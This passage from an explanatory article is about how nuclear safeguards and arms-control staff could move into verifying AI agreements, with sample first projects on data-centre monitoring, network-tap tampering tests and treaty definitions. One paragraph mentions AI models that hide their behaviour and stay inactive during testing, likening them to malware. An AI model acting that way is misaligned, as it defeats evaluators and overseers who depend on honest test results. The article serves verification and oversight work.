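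A further obstacle is that the job of AI inspector does not exist, which makes technical retraining harder to justify. War on the Rocks describes the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September as a confidence-building measure, meant to make each side less opaque and accidents less likely. It includes a channel for reporting AI incidents and another exchange by November. Diplomats can use their skills there, but an inspector needs a rule and a right of access.

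### Changes in nuclear work

Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow* reports that New START expired in February 2026. The right to inspect under the treaty ended with it, making some nuclear work scarcer. That could free some treaty inspectors to work on AI, but none of the people identified here cites the expiry as a reason for doing so. It would also have little direct effect on someone with Krawec's background, because IAEA safeguards do not depend on New START.

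Vaddi, who has stayed in nuclear work, called it "probably a more stagnant field" than emerging technology.

Money may also affect moves more generally. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's programme, Stephen Herzog, a professor at Middlebury, writes that scholars of nuclear disarmament often struggle to get funding and to publish, while funders and journals are increasingly interested in AI and climate risks. He wants funders to treat the three risks as connected, with disarmament at the centre, and does not advise colleagues to leave the field. People in AI verification also complain about money.

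Other nuclear work is growing. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA breaks ground on new Oak Ridge nonproliferation facility* describes a 21,000-square-foot building where staff will improve methods for assessing foreign uranium enrichment. The US nuclear security agency expects to finish it in summer 2028. A new United Nations group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament is due to start work in January 2027, although the United States and Russia voted against the draft resolution to create it.

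American and Chinese officials have also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, possibly including national laboratories. According to Mint, the talks are informal and there is no agreement. If the visits go ahead, the hosts will need people who know how to show a foreign delegation around a secret site, and AI employers might one day want the same people.

### Three first projects

A safeguards analyst, a laboratory engineer and a treaty negotiator would each start with different work. The projects in the table are inferred from their skills and from the gaps that AI researchers describe.

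| | Safeguards analyst | Laboratory engineer | Treaty negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | A public database of data centres in one region | A tampering test for a small network tap | A draft rule on which training runs to declare |
| Main requirement | Public records and satellite images | Two taps and a bench | AI engineers to test the wording |
| Main thing to learn | How power and buildings relate to compute | Network traffic, encryption and firmware | How developers divide and extend training runs |
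| Closest documented example | Krawec's satellite study | None found | Interviews with Gladstone AI |

The analyst has the easiest start, because nobody has to grant access. A first project might cover ten data centres, recording what each company has announced, what its permits allow and what satellite images show. Every entry would have a date and source, and the analyst would flag any contradictions. Krawec suggests using thermal images to estimate energy use.

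The new skill for the analyst would be estimating the number of chips at a site from its power use. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts, and each chip accounts for 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The site could then be running between 50,000 and about 71,000 chips. To narrow that range, the analyst would need to know which chips the company uses and how efficiently it cools them.

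The engineer could start with cheap equipment. Cankaya reports that small demonstrations built from off-the-shelf parts can come close to representing what a treaty would need. The engineer could set up two identical taps, ask a colleague to secretly alter one, and then use seals, inspection and test traffic to work out which had changed. If the colleague made a fresh choice in each of ten rounds, someone guessing would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right.

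Passing that test would not prove the method safe against a government. Help Net Security compares AI models that hide their behaviour to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches its real target. A tap with altered firmware could also behave normally during testing, so the engineer would need help from people who analyse malicious software. Laboratory experience is better suited to a related task that Cankaya's workshop identified, which is preventing physical access to sensitive components on both the prover's and the verifier's side.

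The negotiator could start by writing one page of definitions for the rule Daley considers on declaring large training runs, then ask two AI engineers to apply them separately to the same 20 invented runs. The definitions would need more work wherever the engineers disagreed about whether a run had to be declared. The negotiator would also learn from this exercise which parts of AI training to study.

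Negotiators can also advise on what to leave out of an agreement. Daley notes that the test ban treaty signed in 1963 excluded underground explosions, the category that required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement might likewise start with runs in a few declared data centres and leave smaller or scattered ones for later. The drawback is that a government could move its work into whatever the agreement left out.

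Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI tells Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after a deadly AI accident, and says the technology to check China's compliance does not exist today. If he is right, a negotiator's most useful first draft would be a short agreement that two leaders could adopt quickly, with inspection procedures that engineers had already tested.
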